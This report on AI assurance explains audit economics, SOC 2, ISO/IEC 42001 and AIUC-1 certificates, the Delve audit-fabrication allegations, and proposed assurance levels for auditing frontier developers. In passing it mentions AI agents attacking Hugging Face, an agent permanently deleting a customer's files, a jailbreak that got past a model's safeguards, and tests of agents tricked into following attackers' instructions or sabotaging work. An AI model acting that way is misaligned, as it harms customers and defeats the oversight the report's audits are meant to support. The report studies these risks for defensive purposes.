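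Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had made a similar point a year earlier. They saw too little incentive for companies to adopt assurance without regulation and, in particular, rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. Liability rules could plausibly supply that incentive because they change who bears the loss. A software vendor has much more reason to investigate a model if it must compensate customers for the model's mistakes than if its contract excludes all such claims.

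Partnership on AI starts from the view that assurance is worth more than companies pay for it. Demand could also be low because today's assurance isn't very good. The organisation partly accepts this, since it expects demand to grow as quality improves. Informing buyers makes sense if they underrate good assurance, but if they have correctly judged it to be weak, an information campaign would only sell them something they don't need.

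Ignorance also cannot fully explain why demand might fall short. The break-ins of summer 2026 were in the news for weeks, and any company that follows AI now knows that a developer can lose control of its tests. Even a fully informed customer might decline to pay for an excellent audit.

### How free riding can stop a worthwhile audit

Suppose a thorough audit of a frontier developer costs $5 million and the developer has 1,000 business customers. The audit would save each customer $20,000, partly by finding faults before they do damage and partly because customers would no longer have to investigate the developer themselves. The total savings would be $20 million, four times the audit's cost. But a customer that bought the audit alone would pay $5 million to save $20,000, so none would buy it.

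The customers could split the bill equally. Each would pay $5,000 and be $15,000 better off. But a customer benefits whether or not it pays, because once the auditor has found a hole in the developer's security and the developer has closed it, the data of all 1,000 customers is safer. A customer that doesn't contribute therefore still saves the full $20,000 and keeps its $5,000. Economists call this free riding, and if enough customers try it, the audit never happens.

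An organiser might ask each of 1,000 customers for $6,000 and promise refunds unless at least 834 pay, which is just enough to cover the cost. Customers then needn't fear paying for an audit that doesn't go ahead, but they are still tempted to let others pay. One customer's pledge changes the outcome only if exactly 833 of the other 999 pledge. If they decide independently and the chance that enough will join is about even, the chance of exactly 833 pledges is about 3.4%. The average benefit of pledging is therefore 3.4% of $20,000, or $680. The average cost is about $3,100, because the customer has to pay its $6,000 in slightly more than half of cases, so a customer that cares only about its own costs won't pledge.

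The organiser could instead show the report only to customers who paid, so the others would have to do their own research. But they would still benefit from any repairs the report prompted, because the developer cannot close a security hole for some customers and leave it open for the rest.

Real businesses aren't quite so calculating. Companies join trade associations and pay for shared research, partly because other members notice who contributes. But a frontier developer's customers are spread across many industries, mostly don't know one another, and often compete.

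An audit that prevented break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would also benefit companies that aren't customers, so it would be worth more to society than the $20 million it saves customers. Even if all 1,000 customers cooperated, they would have no financial reason to pay to protect outsiders.

The example depends heavily on how long an audit stays useful. The $20,000 might be what a customer saves if the findings hold for a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make some conclusions misleading within days or weeks. If the findings lasted only two months, roughly the time between new OpenAI models, each customer would save about $3,300 and all of them together $3.3 million, less than the audit costs. Customers would then be right not to buy it, and free riding would not be the reason. Audits of things that change more slowly, such as how a company guards its models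 or who can delay a release, should stay useful longer. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend thorough periodic reviews of these and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

The developer is the obvious party to pay for the audit, because it deals with all 1,000 customers and can recover the $5 million cost through its prices. It needs only $5,000 from each customer, and the audit is worth four times that to them. But the developer will pay only if it expects customers to give it more business or accept higher prices in return. If they choose models on performance and price alone, it gets nothing back. It also takes a risk that its customers don't, since the auditor may find something embarrassing. A separate difficulty is whether an auditor can stay independent of a company that pays it.

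### Can careless developers drive out careful ones?

When customers cannot check a claim, a developer earns no more by telling the truth than by exaggerating. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of faulty used cars to show how this can ruin a market. Economists call the result adverse selection, because the sellers who stay in the market tend to be the ones buyers least want to deal with.

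Imagine two developers, Careful and Careless, whose models perform equally well. Careful protects customers' data and tests its models thoroughly, at a total cost of $80,000 a year per customer. Careless does neither and spends $45,000. A customer who could tell them apart would pay up to $100,000 a year for Careful's service and up to $50,000 for Careless's. But both companies publish the same reassuring statements, so a customer who thinks each is equally likely to be the careful one will pay no more than the average, $75,000. At that price, Careful loses $5,000 a year on each customer, while Careless makes $30,000.

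The owner of a sound used car keeps it off the market, but a developer that has spent billions of dollars on computing is more likely to stay in business and cut its precautions, since customers won't notice. The result for customers is much the same. Both companies are now careless, customers learn to pay no more than $50,000, and nobody sells the most valuable service.

If customers believed an audit, the careful company could sell at a profit. The audit would add $5,000 per customer, bringing the company's cost to $85,000, and it could charge up to $100,000. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* similarly argues that buyers today have no reliable, independent basis for judging whether AI systems will perform as promised, and that vendors "cannot credibly differentiate good systems from weak ones". Resaro sells assurance, so it benefits if people accept this argument.

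Resaro's claim is too strong for frontier models, because customers can test much of what they care about. That probably explains why business spending on AI has soared, even though Akerlof's reasoning implies that buyers would lose confidence and leave. Any adverse selection is therefore likely to affect what customers can't test, such as internal monitoring, the security of stored data and the decision to delay a release. Developers would compete hard on speed and accuracy and be tempted to save money on the rest.

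Several things limit that temptation. A developer sells to the same customers year after year, so a serious breach can cost it more than the precautions would have. Courts and regulators can punish false statements. Many people at these companies also care about safety for its own sake. These checks are weaker for dangers that may not appear for years, or that outsiders might never trace to their source.

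Economists more hopefully suggest that audits could spread without a law, but only if customers notice which developers have not been audited and think less of them for it. A developer with good practices should want an audit to prove it. Customers would then assume that developers without one are below average, which gives the best of those a reason to get audited too. If this reasoning continues, everyone except the worst developer ends up with an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let METR's researchers inside, which might be the start of such a process. But the procurement staff whom techUK described rarely ask for a model card, and they would not notice a missing audit. Developers also have legitimate reasons to refuse an audit, such as protecting secrets from rivals, so customers can't be sure what a refusal means.

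### Could large buyers, cloud providers or shared assessments solve the problem?

Real customers differ greatly in size, unlike the 1,000 equal customers in the worked example. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the developers' revenue. If the benefits of an audit were as concentrated, 10 of the 1,000 customers would receive $16 million of the $20 million, or $1.6 million each. None would pay $5 million alone, but any four would together gain $6.4 million. Getting four companies to agree is much easier than getting 834 to, so free riding looks much less serious once size is taken into account.

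However, the biggest spenders may not want the audit that other customers need. Many are technology companies, and EY's March survey suggests that such companies place a high value on speed. A large customer can also seek private assurances, such as a call with the developer's security team or a special contract clause on data. Once satisfied, it has no reason to share what it learned with smaller customers, such as a dental practice, that use the same model. Large customers also don't always have leverage, since even they could not opt out of Fable 5's data storage rule.

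Governments are large buyers and have reason to consider how their purchases affect others. According to Wahl, Partnership on AI wants them to favour independently assured systems and eventually to buy only those. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring audits of frontier developers in public contracts, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A developer that passed an audit to win a government contract could show the report to its other customers at almost no extra cost. The dental practice would again be a free rider, but this would do no harm because the government would already have paid.

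Cloud providers have a stronger commercial reason to commission an audit than most customers do. If 400 of the 1,000 customers reach the developer through one cloud provider, the audit is worth $8 million to that group. The provider could commission it for $5 million and recover the cost by adding $12,500 to each customer's bill, leaving each customer $7,500 better off. The provider also employs people who can read the results, and the developer would find it hard to ignore a company that brings in so many sales.

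Cloud providers are seldom neutral, because they invest in developers or sell models of their own. A provider that published a damaging report about its own models or a developer it had invested in would hurt its sales or investment, and a report that damaged a competitor would raise suspicion about the provider's motives. Such conflicts don't always decide what a company does. Amazon reportedly exposed the Fable 5 jailbreak even though it invests in Anthropic. A bigger limitation is that a cloud provider can't see a developer's training data, unreleased models or internal tests unless the developer agrees to show them, although it knows how a model runs on its own machines. It also can't add the charge for an audit to the bills of customers that buy directly from the developer.

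A shared assessment avoids most of these conflicts. Instead of 1,000 customers each sending the developer a questionnaire, one assessor asks the questions and all the customers read the answers. If each customer spends $8,000 in staff time on its own review, together they spend $8 million, which is more than the audit would cost, and get only the answers the developer chooses to write down. They could put that money toward the audit instead, but each would first have to trust the shared report enough to stop doing its own review, and a bank's regulator might not allow the bank to do that.

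The best reason to doubt that free riding makes an audit impossible is that shared assessments have worked before. A SOC 2 report benefits all of a service company's customers, and any one of them could leave the others to pay for it, yet many developers have one. The service company pays because enough customers ask for the report by name, and not having one can delay or lose a sale. Each customer only has to add a line to a questionnaire, which takes so little effort that free riding hardly matters.

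A purchasing officer can require a SOC 2 report without understanding encryption, because SOC 2 has published criteria and a large profession of accountants ready to apply them. Customers of a frontier developer could require assurance in the same way if they knew what to ask for, but no comparably settled criteria exist for how a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities, monitor its own agents or decide to delay a release. A purchasing officer who wanted assurance on those subjects would have to write the requirements and then judge whether the answer met them.

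## What do today's certificates and audit reports verify?

A business that asks an AI supplier for outside evidence will usually receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or, if it is buying an AI agent, an AIUC-1 certificate. A good SOC 2 report is fairly strong evidence about how a supplier protects data, and an AIUC-1 certificate is some evidence about how an agent behaves under attack. None of the three shows whether a frontier developer would delay the release of an unsafe model.

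### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion on controls

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for a SOC 2 report, and a licensed accounting firm examines the company against them. The criteria are general goals, such as letting only authorised people into a system. Each company chooses the rules and technical safeguards, called controls, that it uses to meet them. Every report covers security, but the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Two suppliers' SOC 2 reports can therefore cover very different things.

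A SOC 2 report, though often called a certificate, is an accountant's opinion on particular controls over a particular period, as Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains. It does not guarantee that the company has no security problems.

For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges only whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, according to Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)*. Suppose a supplier promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant might read the rule and look at the software that closes accounts. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant would also list the people who left in those months and check when each account was closed.

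Accountants usually test a sample, so a clean result leaves some doubt. Suppose 200 people left a supplier and the accountant checks 25 of their accounts. If the supplier closed ten of the 200 accounts late, the accountant has about a three in four chance of finding at least one of them. If it closed only two late, the chance is less than one in four, even though a thief needs only one open account.

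A SOC 2 report has no official expiry date, but most customers want one covering a period that ended within the past year. Accounting firms set their own fees. As a rough guide, a small software company pays tens of thousands of dollars for a report, and a company the size of OpenAI presumably pays much more.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have Type 2 reports for business products. According to State of AI, a small reference website, one of OpenAI's reports covered 1 January to 30 June 2025. OpenAI has probably replaced it since, but a customer with only that report would know nothing about OpenAI's controls in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

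### What should a buyer read in a SOC 2 report?

Suppliers share SOC 2 reports privately, usually after the customer signs a confidentiality agreement. They can also publish a SOC 3 report, which Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* describes as a version for general use, but this version leaves out the detailed tests and results. In *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's advice to businesses, Lazzarotti argues that customers should not treat a supplier's SOC 2 report as a formality.

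Suppose an insurer wants to buy a program that summarises claims, and the program's vendor uses a frontier developer's model. The insurer should first read the accountant's overall opinion in the audit report. If the opinion is "qualified", the accountant found a significant problem, which the report describes.

The insurer should then check which products the report covers. An auditor may have examined the vendor's older document storage before the vendor launched the claims program. A frontier developer's report may cover its API, its chat product for businesses, or both.

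The period an audit report covers matters because vendors keep changing their products. If the period ended in March and the vendor moved to a new model in April, the accountant did not test the new setup. Vendors often cover such gaps with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the accountant does not verify the letter.

The longest part of a Type 2 report lists each control, how the accountant tested it and the result. An exception is a case in which a control failed. A report can contain exceptions even when the overall opinion is favourable, so the insurer has to read the list. If two employees took their security training late, the insurer can probably ignore it. If an engineer could read customers' documents without permission, the insurer should ask what the vendor did about it. A few exceptions can be reassuring, because they suggest that the accountant tested the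 controls properly.

A vendor's audit report may leave out the controls at its subcontractors, and the vendor's accountant would rarely test OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems. The insurer therefore also needs the developer's own report. It may not know which developer to ask, because a vendor's subcontractor list can omit the AI model provider. State of AI includes this omission among the gaps auditors found in 2026.

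Finally, the report lists the controls that the vendor leaves to its customers. For example, the insurer may have to remove its former employees from the program or choose how long the vendor keeps documents. If it doesn't, its data may be unsafe even though the accountant found all the vendor's controls in order.

### Does SOC 2 cover AI?

SOC 2 does not yet have criteria written for AI, though accountants can apply its general criteria to an AI company. Schellman, which examines companies for SOC 2 reports, acknowledges that the criteria were not designed to cover all the risks of AI. State of AI lists gaps such as new models that bypassed a company's normal approval process and model versions that nobody could trace to their training data. Better approval of changes might have prevented some of the accidental faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, but a company can approve every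 change properly and still have a model that gives poor answers.

In October 2026 the AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria that mention AI governance, model monitoring, training data management and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft also covers prompt manipulation, in which someone tricks a model with hidden or misleading instructions, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in its training data. In November the AICPA proposed a separate update to the criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

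Many customers may not see a report under the AICPA's proposed criteria before 2028 or 2029. The AICPA is accepting comments on the October draft until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier.

The AI topics may also be less demanding than they look. They are "points of focus", which help a company and its accountant decide whether the company meets a broader criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under existing guidance, a company's controls don't have to address every point. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a company could have no control against data poisoning and still meet the broader criterion. The list would still help a purchasing officer who doesn't know what to ask.

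### Are "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports credible?

Dozens of software companies now sell tools that help businesses obtain SOC 2 reports, and some promise results in weeks or hours. The tools can save a lot of work by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems, instead of having the client send dozens of screenshots. But in February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that accountants fear this marketing pressures them to cut corners.

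Most of these software companies are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign a report. Some refer clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and their advertising suggests thousands of reports a year. A firm with few examiners can hardly consider each client's particular risks at that pace. Terry O'Brien of Schellman described reports from such firms as identical except for the client's logo. Schellman and other established firms have a commercial reason to complain because they lose business to cheaper competitors, but anyone with several of these reports can check his claim by comparing them.

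A much more serious dispute began in March 2026, when DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused Delve, a compliance software start-up, of inventing evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms simply approved. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the anonymous accusers were former customers with a leaked spreadsheet, and they alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve had said in January that it had more than 1,000 customers.

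Delve denied that it generates the reports, according to Development Corporate. Similar wording across reports would prove little on its own, because accountants reuse a lot of standard text. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes a more damaging claim, that drafts contained the auditors' conclusions before clients had supplied any evidence, which could not happen in an honest examination.

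On 20 March, TBPN Digest's *Anonymous Substack accuses Delve of fabricating SOC 2 and HIPAA compliance audits* (2026) reported no formal investigation or enforcement action. By early December, no regulator, court or accounting body was publicly known to have punished Delve or the firms that signed the reports. Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, but Captain Compliance also describes an accusation that Delve stole open-source code, so its departure does not settle whether the reports were false. The lack of a sanction does not clear anyone either, because disciplinary cases against accountants can be slow.

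The AICPA responded to the wider problem through peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. In May 2026 it warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 examination is often not enough. If they see signs of trouble, such as an unrealistically short timetable, they may now compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests from about five examinations led by different partners. If a firm has used the same assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client, reviewers will probably find that its work fell below professional standards. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* mentions corrective steps, such as changes to the firm's quality management, but no punishments.

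No frontier developer is known to have used Delve. Business customers face more risk from small software vendors that build products on frontier models and may need a report quickly to win a contract. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed report may themselves be liable. A customer can reduce the risk by checking the accounting firm's size and peer review results, and whether the accountant tested the controls or mostly accepted the vendor's claims about them.

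### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages its AI work

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission set the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies are audited against it by certification bodies, which national accreditation bodies approve. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, requires auditors to have specialist knowledge of AI, according to EVS's *Auditing AI management systems* (2025).

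ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for AI. Auditors read risk assessments, interview staff and look for records showing that people followed the rules. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it. State of AI reports that by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the major cloud providers all held a certificate or were working towards one. This doesn't establish whether OpenAI or Google had obtained theirs, so a customer can ask for the certificate and check which parts of the company it covers.

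Certifying a management system is different from testing a model. Suppose a developer requires a risk assessment before each release. A certification auditor can confirm that staff wrote the assessment and that a manager approved it. A tester would instead send the model 1,000 dangerous requests and count how many it answered. If it answered 50, the manager might have known and released the model anyway, in which case the developer would have followed its rules and could keep its certificate. The certificate also stays valid when the developer releases a new model, while the test result applies only to the old one.

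A certified company can still have serious faults, so its certificate does not prove to customers that every safeguard is working. Unless Anthropic lost its certificate without announcing it, it was certified throughout the eleven months when its biological weapons filters missed contractors' conversations. The auditors may not have examined that part of the company, or they may have checked only that Anthropic had a procedure for finding and correcting such faults.

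Accountants could examine both how well an AI system works and how a company manages it. Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, told the Journal of Accountancy that checks of how a system functions would probably happen at the developer, while businesses that use the system might get more checks of governance. But according to the same article, developers rarely let outsiders check their software, and the certificate Anthropic obtained covers governance.

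### AIUC-1: tests of an AI agent

The AIUC-1 standard combines an audit of a company's controls with tests of its AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sets the criteria. It is a San Francisco start-up that announced $15 million in funding in July 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The standard has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service.

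Accredited firms such as Schellman carry out the audits, and BSI offers the part that covers a company's policies and operating controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). An auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent must then withstand thousands of prompts designed to make it fail, according to Sensiba. Sensiba, itself one of the scheme's auditors, calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification for agents. The controls review takes place every year and the technical tests at least every three months. No reliable public figure for the cost is known.

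Quarterly testing is frequent for a certificate, but the company behind an AI agent could switch to a newer model between tests. A customer should ask whether a switch triggers an immediate retest.

AIUC's independence is open to question. Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits the scheme's auditors itself, whereas an outside body approves the auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also sells both certification and insurance, and its founders include people from Anthropic.

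The AICPA's involvement could make the scheme more credible. In October the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is still in a pilot phase and should fully launch in early 2027.

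KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's professionals and records their expertise. The agent went through more than 900 tests, including attempts to make it invent facts or follow an attacker's instructions, and KPMG said they revealed no critical or major weakness. CFO Dive reported that Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at the firm, called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it did not remove the risks.

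Some simple arithmetic supports her caution. An agent that fails seriously once in every 300 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of passing 900 tests without a serious failure:

(299/300)^900 ≈ 0.05

Even a perfect score on 900 tests cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of about one in 300. At that rate, an agent that handles 3,000 conversations a day would fail in about ten of them. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the tests are deliberately difficult, but it could be higher against a skilled attacker who keeps looking for a weakness the testers missed.

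No frontier developer is known to hold an AIUC-1 certificate. The known holders mostly sell products that use AI agents. They include the coding companies Cursor and Lovable, and BlackLine, which sells finance software and announced its certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A certificate for one of these agents is only indirect evidence of how the underlying model behaves, and only when it runs with that company's instructions and safeguards. The same model may behave very differently in another product.

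### How do the schemes answer a customer's main questions?

| Customer's question | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is my data protected? | Good evidence for the controls and products covered | Evidence of a process for managing data in AI work | Evidence from an audit and from tests of one agent |
| Does the model behave reliably? | Little evidence | Evidence that the company manages the risk, but no test result | Some evidence about one agent |
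| Can someone misuse it? | Some evidence about who has access | Evidence that the company considers misuse | Some evidence about known attacks on one agent |
| Would the developer delay an unsafe release? | None | At most, evidence of an approval process | None |

SOC 2 reports are most useful for checking how a developer handles data. For example, an accountant could test whether Anthropic deletes Fable 5 records after 30 days, if Anthropic included that control in the examination. A report that covers only security might omit it, so a customer with sensitive documents should check that the report also covers confidentiality. Even then, the accountant usually tests a sample of records from a past period, and a court order can later force the developer to keep data.

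The SOC 2 category that concerns reliability, processing integrity, covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. This is easy to misunderstand, because the insurer's program might send every claim to the model and return every summary to the right employee, yet the summaries could still contain errors. The insurer will learn more about their accuracy by comparing a few hundred summaries with the original claims.

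Misuse can mean that an outsider tricks a customer's agent into revealing data, or that someone uses a model to attack other people. AIUC-1 tests are most relevant to the first kind. They would not have settled the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, which concerned what the underlying model could do for anyone who got past its safeguards.

None of the schemes gives a customer good grounds to believe that a developer would delay a release if it meant losing sales. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might see that a senior manager must approve each model, but not how that manager would decide when a competitor is about to launch. Past decisions would be better evidence. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after one of its teams had seen warning signs. Reviewers would need to examine the whole developer, including its internal records and unreleased models, to judge a decision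 like that.

### Why the schemes are still useful as a minimum

A supplier can harm a customer in many ways that have little to do with advanced AI. A former employee may keep access to a database, or a vendor may store documents for longer than it promised. SOC 2 examinations are good at finding such failures, and they give the supplier a reason to fix them before the accountant checks. Customers benefit even if they never understand how the model works.

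The schemes also fit how businesses already buy. Inc. notes that meeting such standards can determine whether a supplier wins a contract with a large company or a government. The AICPA's draft criteria and its work with AIUC show that accountants can extend a system buyers already know to cover AI.

The main danger is that a report gives customers false comfort. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how, once a vendor hands over its SOC 2 report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". Customers who stop asking questions once they have a report could be worse off than if they had none. But this is a reason to read reports more carefully, since ignoring them would leave customers with even less information about the vendor's controls.

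A sensible minimum would be recent Type 2 reports from both the software vendor and the frontier developer, each covering the product and the confidentiality of customers' data. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a useful addition when a supplier's AI affects important decisions, such as medical treatment or loans. AIUC-1 makes most sense for an agent that can spend money, change records or deal with the public. Some suppliers already hold all three, including Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors (Fieldguide, 2026).

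Tahirkheli advises companies to match the amount of testing to an agent's purpose, authority and access, and does not think every agent needs a certificate. The same flexibility makes sense for new suppliers, which may not have operated long enough to get a Type 2 report. A customer could accept a Type 1 report at first, share only non-sensitive data, and set a date in the contract for the Type 2 report.

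## What would an audit of a frontier developer involve, and who could do it independently?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that would cover a frontier developer as a whole, which no SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. Private companies or non-profits would do the audits, while governments would set minimum rules and supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't want governments to do most of the auditing, because public agencies struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and because it would give one institution a great deal of power over AI.

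Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could gain work if developers accepted it. The proposal is still useful to customers because it states what each kind of audit would miss.

### What would the auditors examine?

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse is the use of a model to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Unintended behaviour includes errors and misaligned actions, such as an agent permanently deleting a customer's files. Information security covers the theft of a model or of customers' data. Emergent social phenomena include emotional dependence on a chatbot and conversations that encourage self-harm. In each category, auditors would verify the developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the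 law and good industry practice.

In a comparison with the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database, this list covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very serious harm. The comparison is a fair test for harms that people already report, but it would miss a rare disaster. The list also leaves out most commercial risks, so an audit based on it would not warn a customer about a price rise or the retirement of a model.

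Auditors need to examine the whole company because a finding about one part can be correct and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might show that a developer's main chatbot is safe and never learn about an internal model with fewer safeguards. An audit of Anthropic's public product alone would probably have missed the gap in its biological weapons filters that affected conversations with contractors.

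Even a thorough test of the right model may reveal little about the product that customers use, because the developer can change the instructions, filters and tools around it. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe, as when a model refuses a harmful request but an agent built on it completes the same task in many innocent-looking steps. A developer may also protect its API well but its training machines badly, and a thief who copied the model's parameters from those machines could run it without the safeguards that customers see.

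Auditors would study a developer's computing hardware and management as well as its models. If a developer can't explain how it used a large amount of computing power, it may have trained an undisclosed model or kept poor records. Interviews can show who has the power to delay a release and what pressure staff face when writing safety reports.

### How could auditors see enough without leaking secrets?

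An auditor with "black-box" access can send a model requests and read the answers, much as a customer does. "Grey-box" access shows some of the model's inner workings, and "white-box" access shows all of them, including the parameters. Auditors may also need a version without safeguards, to learn what a user could do if the safeguards failed. To audit the rest of the company, they need documents such as incident reports, meeting notes and records of computing use.

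Developers have good reason to fear leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on locked-down computers, and that only some team members see the most sensitive material. Companies considering a merger already share secrets in similar ways. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train a model to answer them. Software called PySyft can hide each side's material from the other, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

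Evaluators also become targets for attackers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few staff may see. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably ask for better security before it shares its parameters, but it could also use security as an excuse to refuse access. If a developer refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it.

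Customers would see much less than the auditors. Under the proposal, the developer's board and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The public version can leave out most of the best evidence, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Customers would then be relying on the auditor's word instead of the developer's, so it matters a great deal who the auditor is and who pays it.

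The summary would also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. If the developer made an important change, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until auditors looked again. An insurer that relied on the certificate would know when to repeat its own tests.

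Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as an important change. If every new filter setting counted, the certificate might lapse so often that customers ignored it. But it would have stayed valid through the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 if only new models counted. Automated checks of the model's behaviour could help, because they would detect actual changes without relying on the developer to report them.

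### What would each level of assurance tell a customer?

A developer's promise not to train its models on business customers' data without their agreement illustrates what the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) mean for a customer.

In an AAL-1 audit, auditors examine one system. They test several versions of the model for dangerous abilities, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. They accept most of what the company tells them. To check the training promise, they would read the data policy and get a written statement that staff follow it. They would notice if the policy contradicted the promise, but probably not if engineers ignored the policy.

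Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic safety report among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its argument with METR, including an unredacted version. METR could therefore tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable, which they could not have judged from the public report.

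In an AAL-2 audit, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examine is the one customers use, and ask staff in several departments how decisions are really made. They still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

AAL-2 auditors could search a random sample of the training data for customers' documents. This could rule out large-scale use of customers' data but not a small leak. If one in every 1,000 training documents came from business customers, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include some. If the share were one in a million, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any, even though a training set of ten billion documents would contain 10,000 of them.

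AAL-3 auditors stay for years and may examine any system, decision or record. They see all the training data and monitor computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. They could open ordinary business accounts, send the model made-up documents and search every training set for them. Finding the documents would show that the developer had broken its promise not to train on business customers' data. The audit still depends on the monitoring tools working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

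AAL-4 is for a developer that may be trying hard to cheat. Several teams would make unannounced inspections, check chips for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. They would probably catch even an engineer who secretly trained a small model on customers' files, although they might miss a completely new way of cheating. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. Few business customers would need this much certainty about how a supplier uses their data.

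The table gives their estimates from January 2026. They describe the costs as very uncertain, and the 2027 dates depended on large investments starting soon.

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
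| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer because auditors can already do it and it improves on relying on the developer alone. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Those companies are the first to build models with new and poorly understood abilities, so an auditor's mistake about them could do more harm. The leading group might, for example, include any company whose best system in the past year was within three months of the state of the art.

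The main obstacle to AAL-3 and AAL-4 is that auditors must show that nothing important is missing from what they see. An employee can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model's parameters out of a building on a USB stick. Auditors who find no record of such acts learn little unless they know the records are complete. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove facts about a training run without revealing the data, but they are still too inefficient to use on frontier models.

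METR's recent work at Anthropic falls somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The six METR staff involved have deeper access than an AAL-1 audit requires, but METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and the assessment answered a fairly narrow question. METR mainly studies whether developers might lose control of their models, so a business that wants an outsider to check the training promise will probably need a different auditor.

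### What happens when a company pays its own auditor?

In the auditee-pays model, the company chooses and pays the auditor that examines it. This is how companies buy SOC 2 reports and most financial audits. The contract can rule out extra pay for a favourable result, but the auditor still knows that it may lose next year's work if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting scandals, as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

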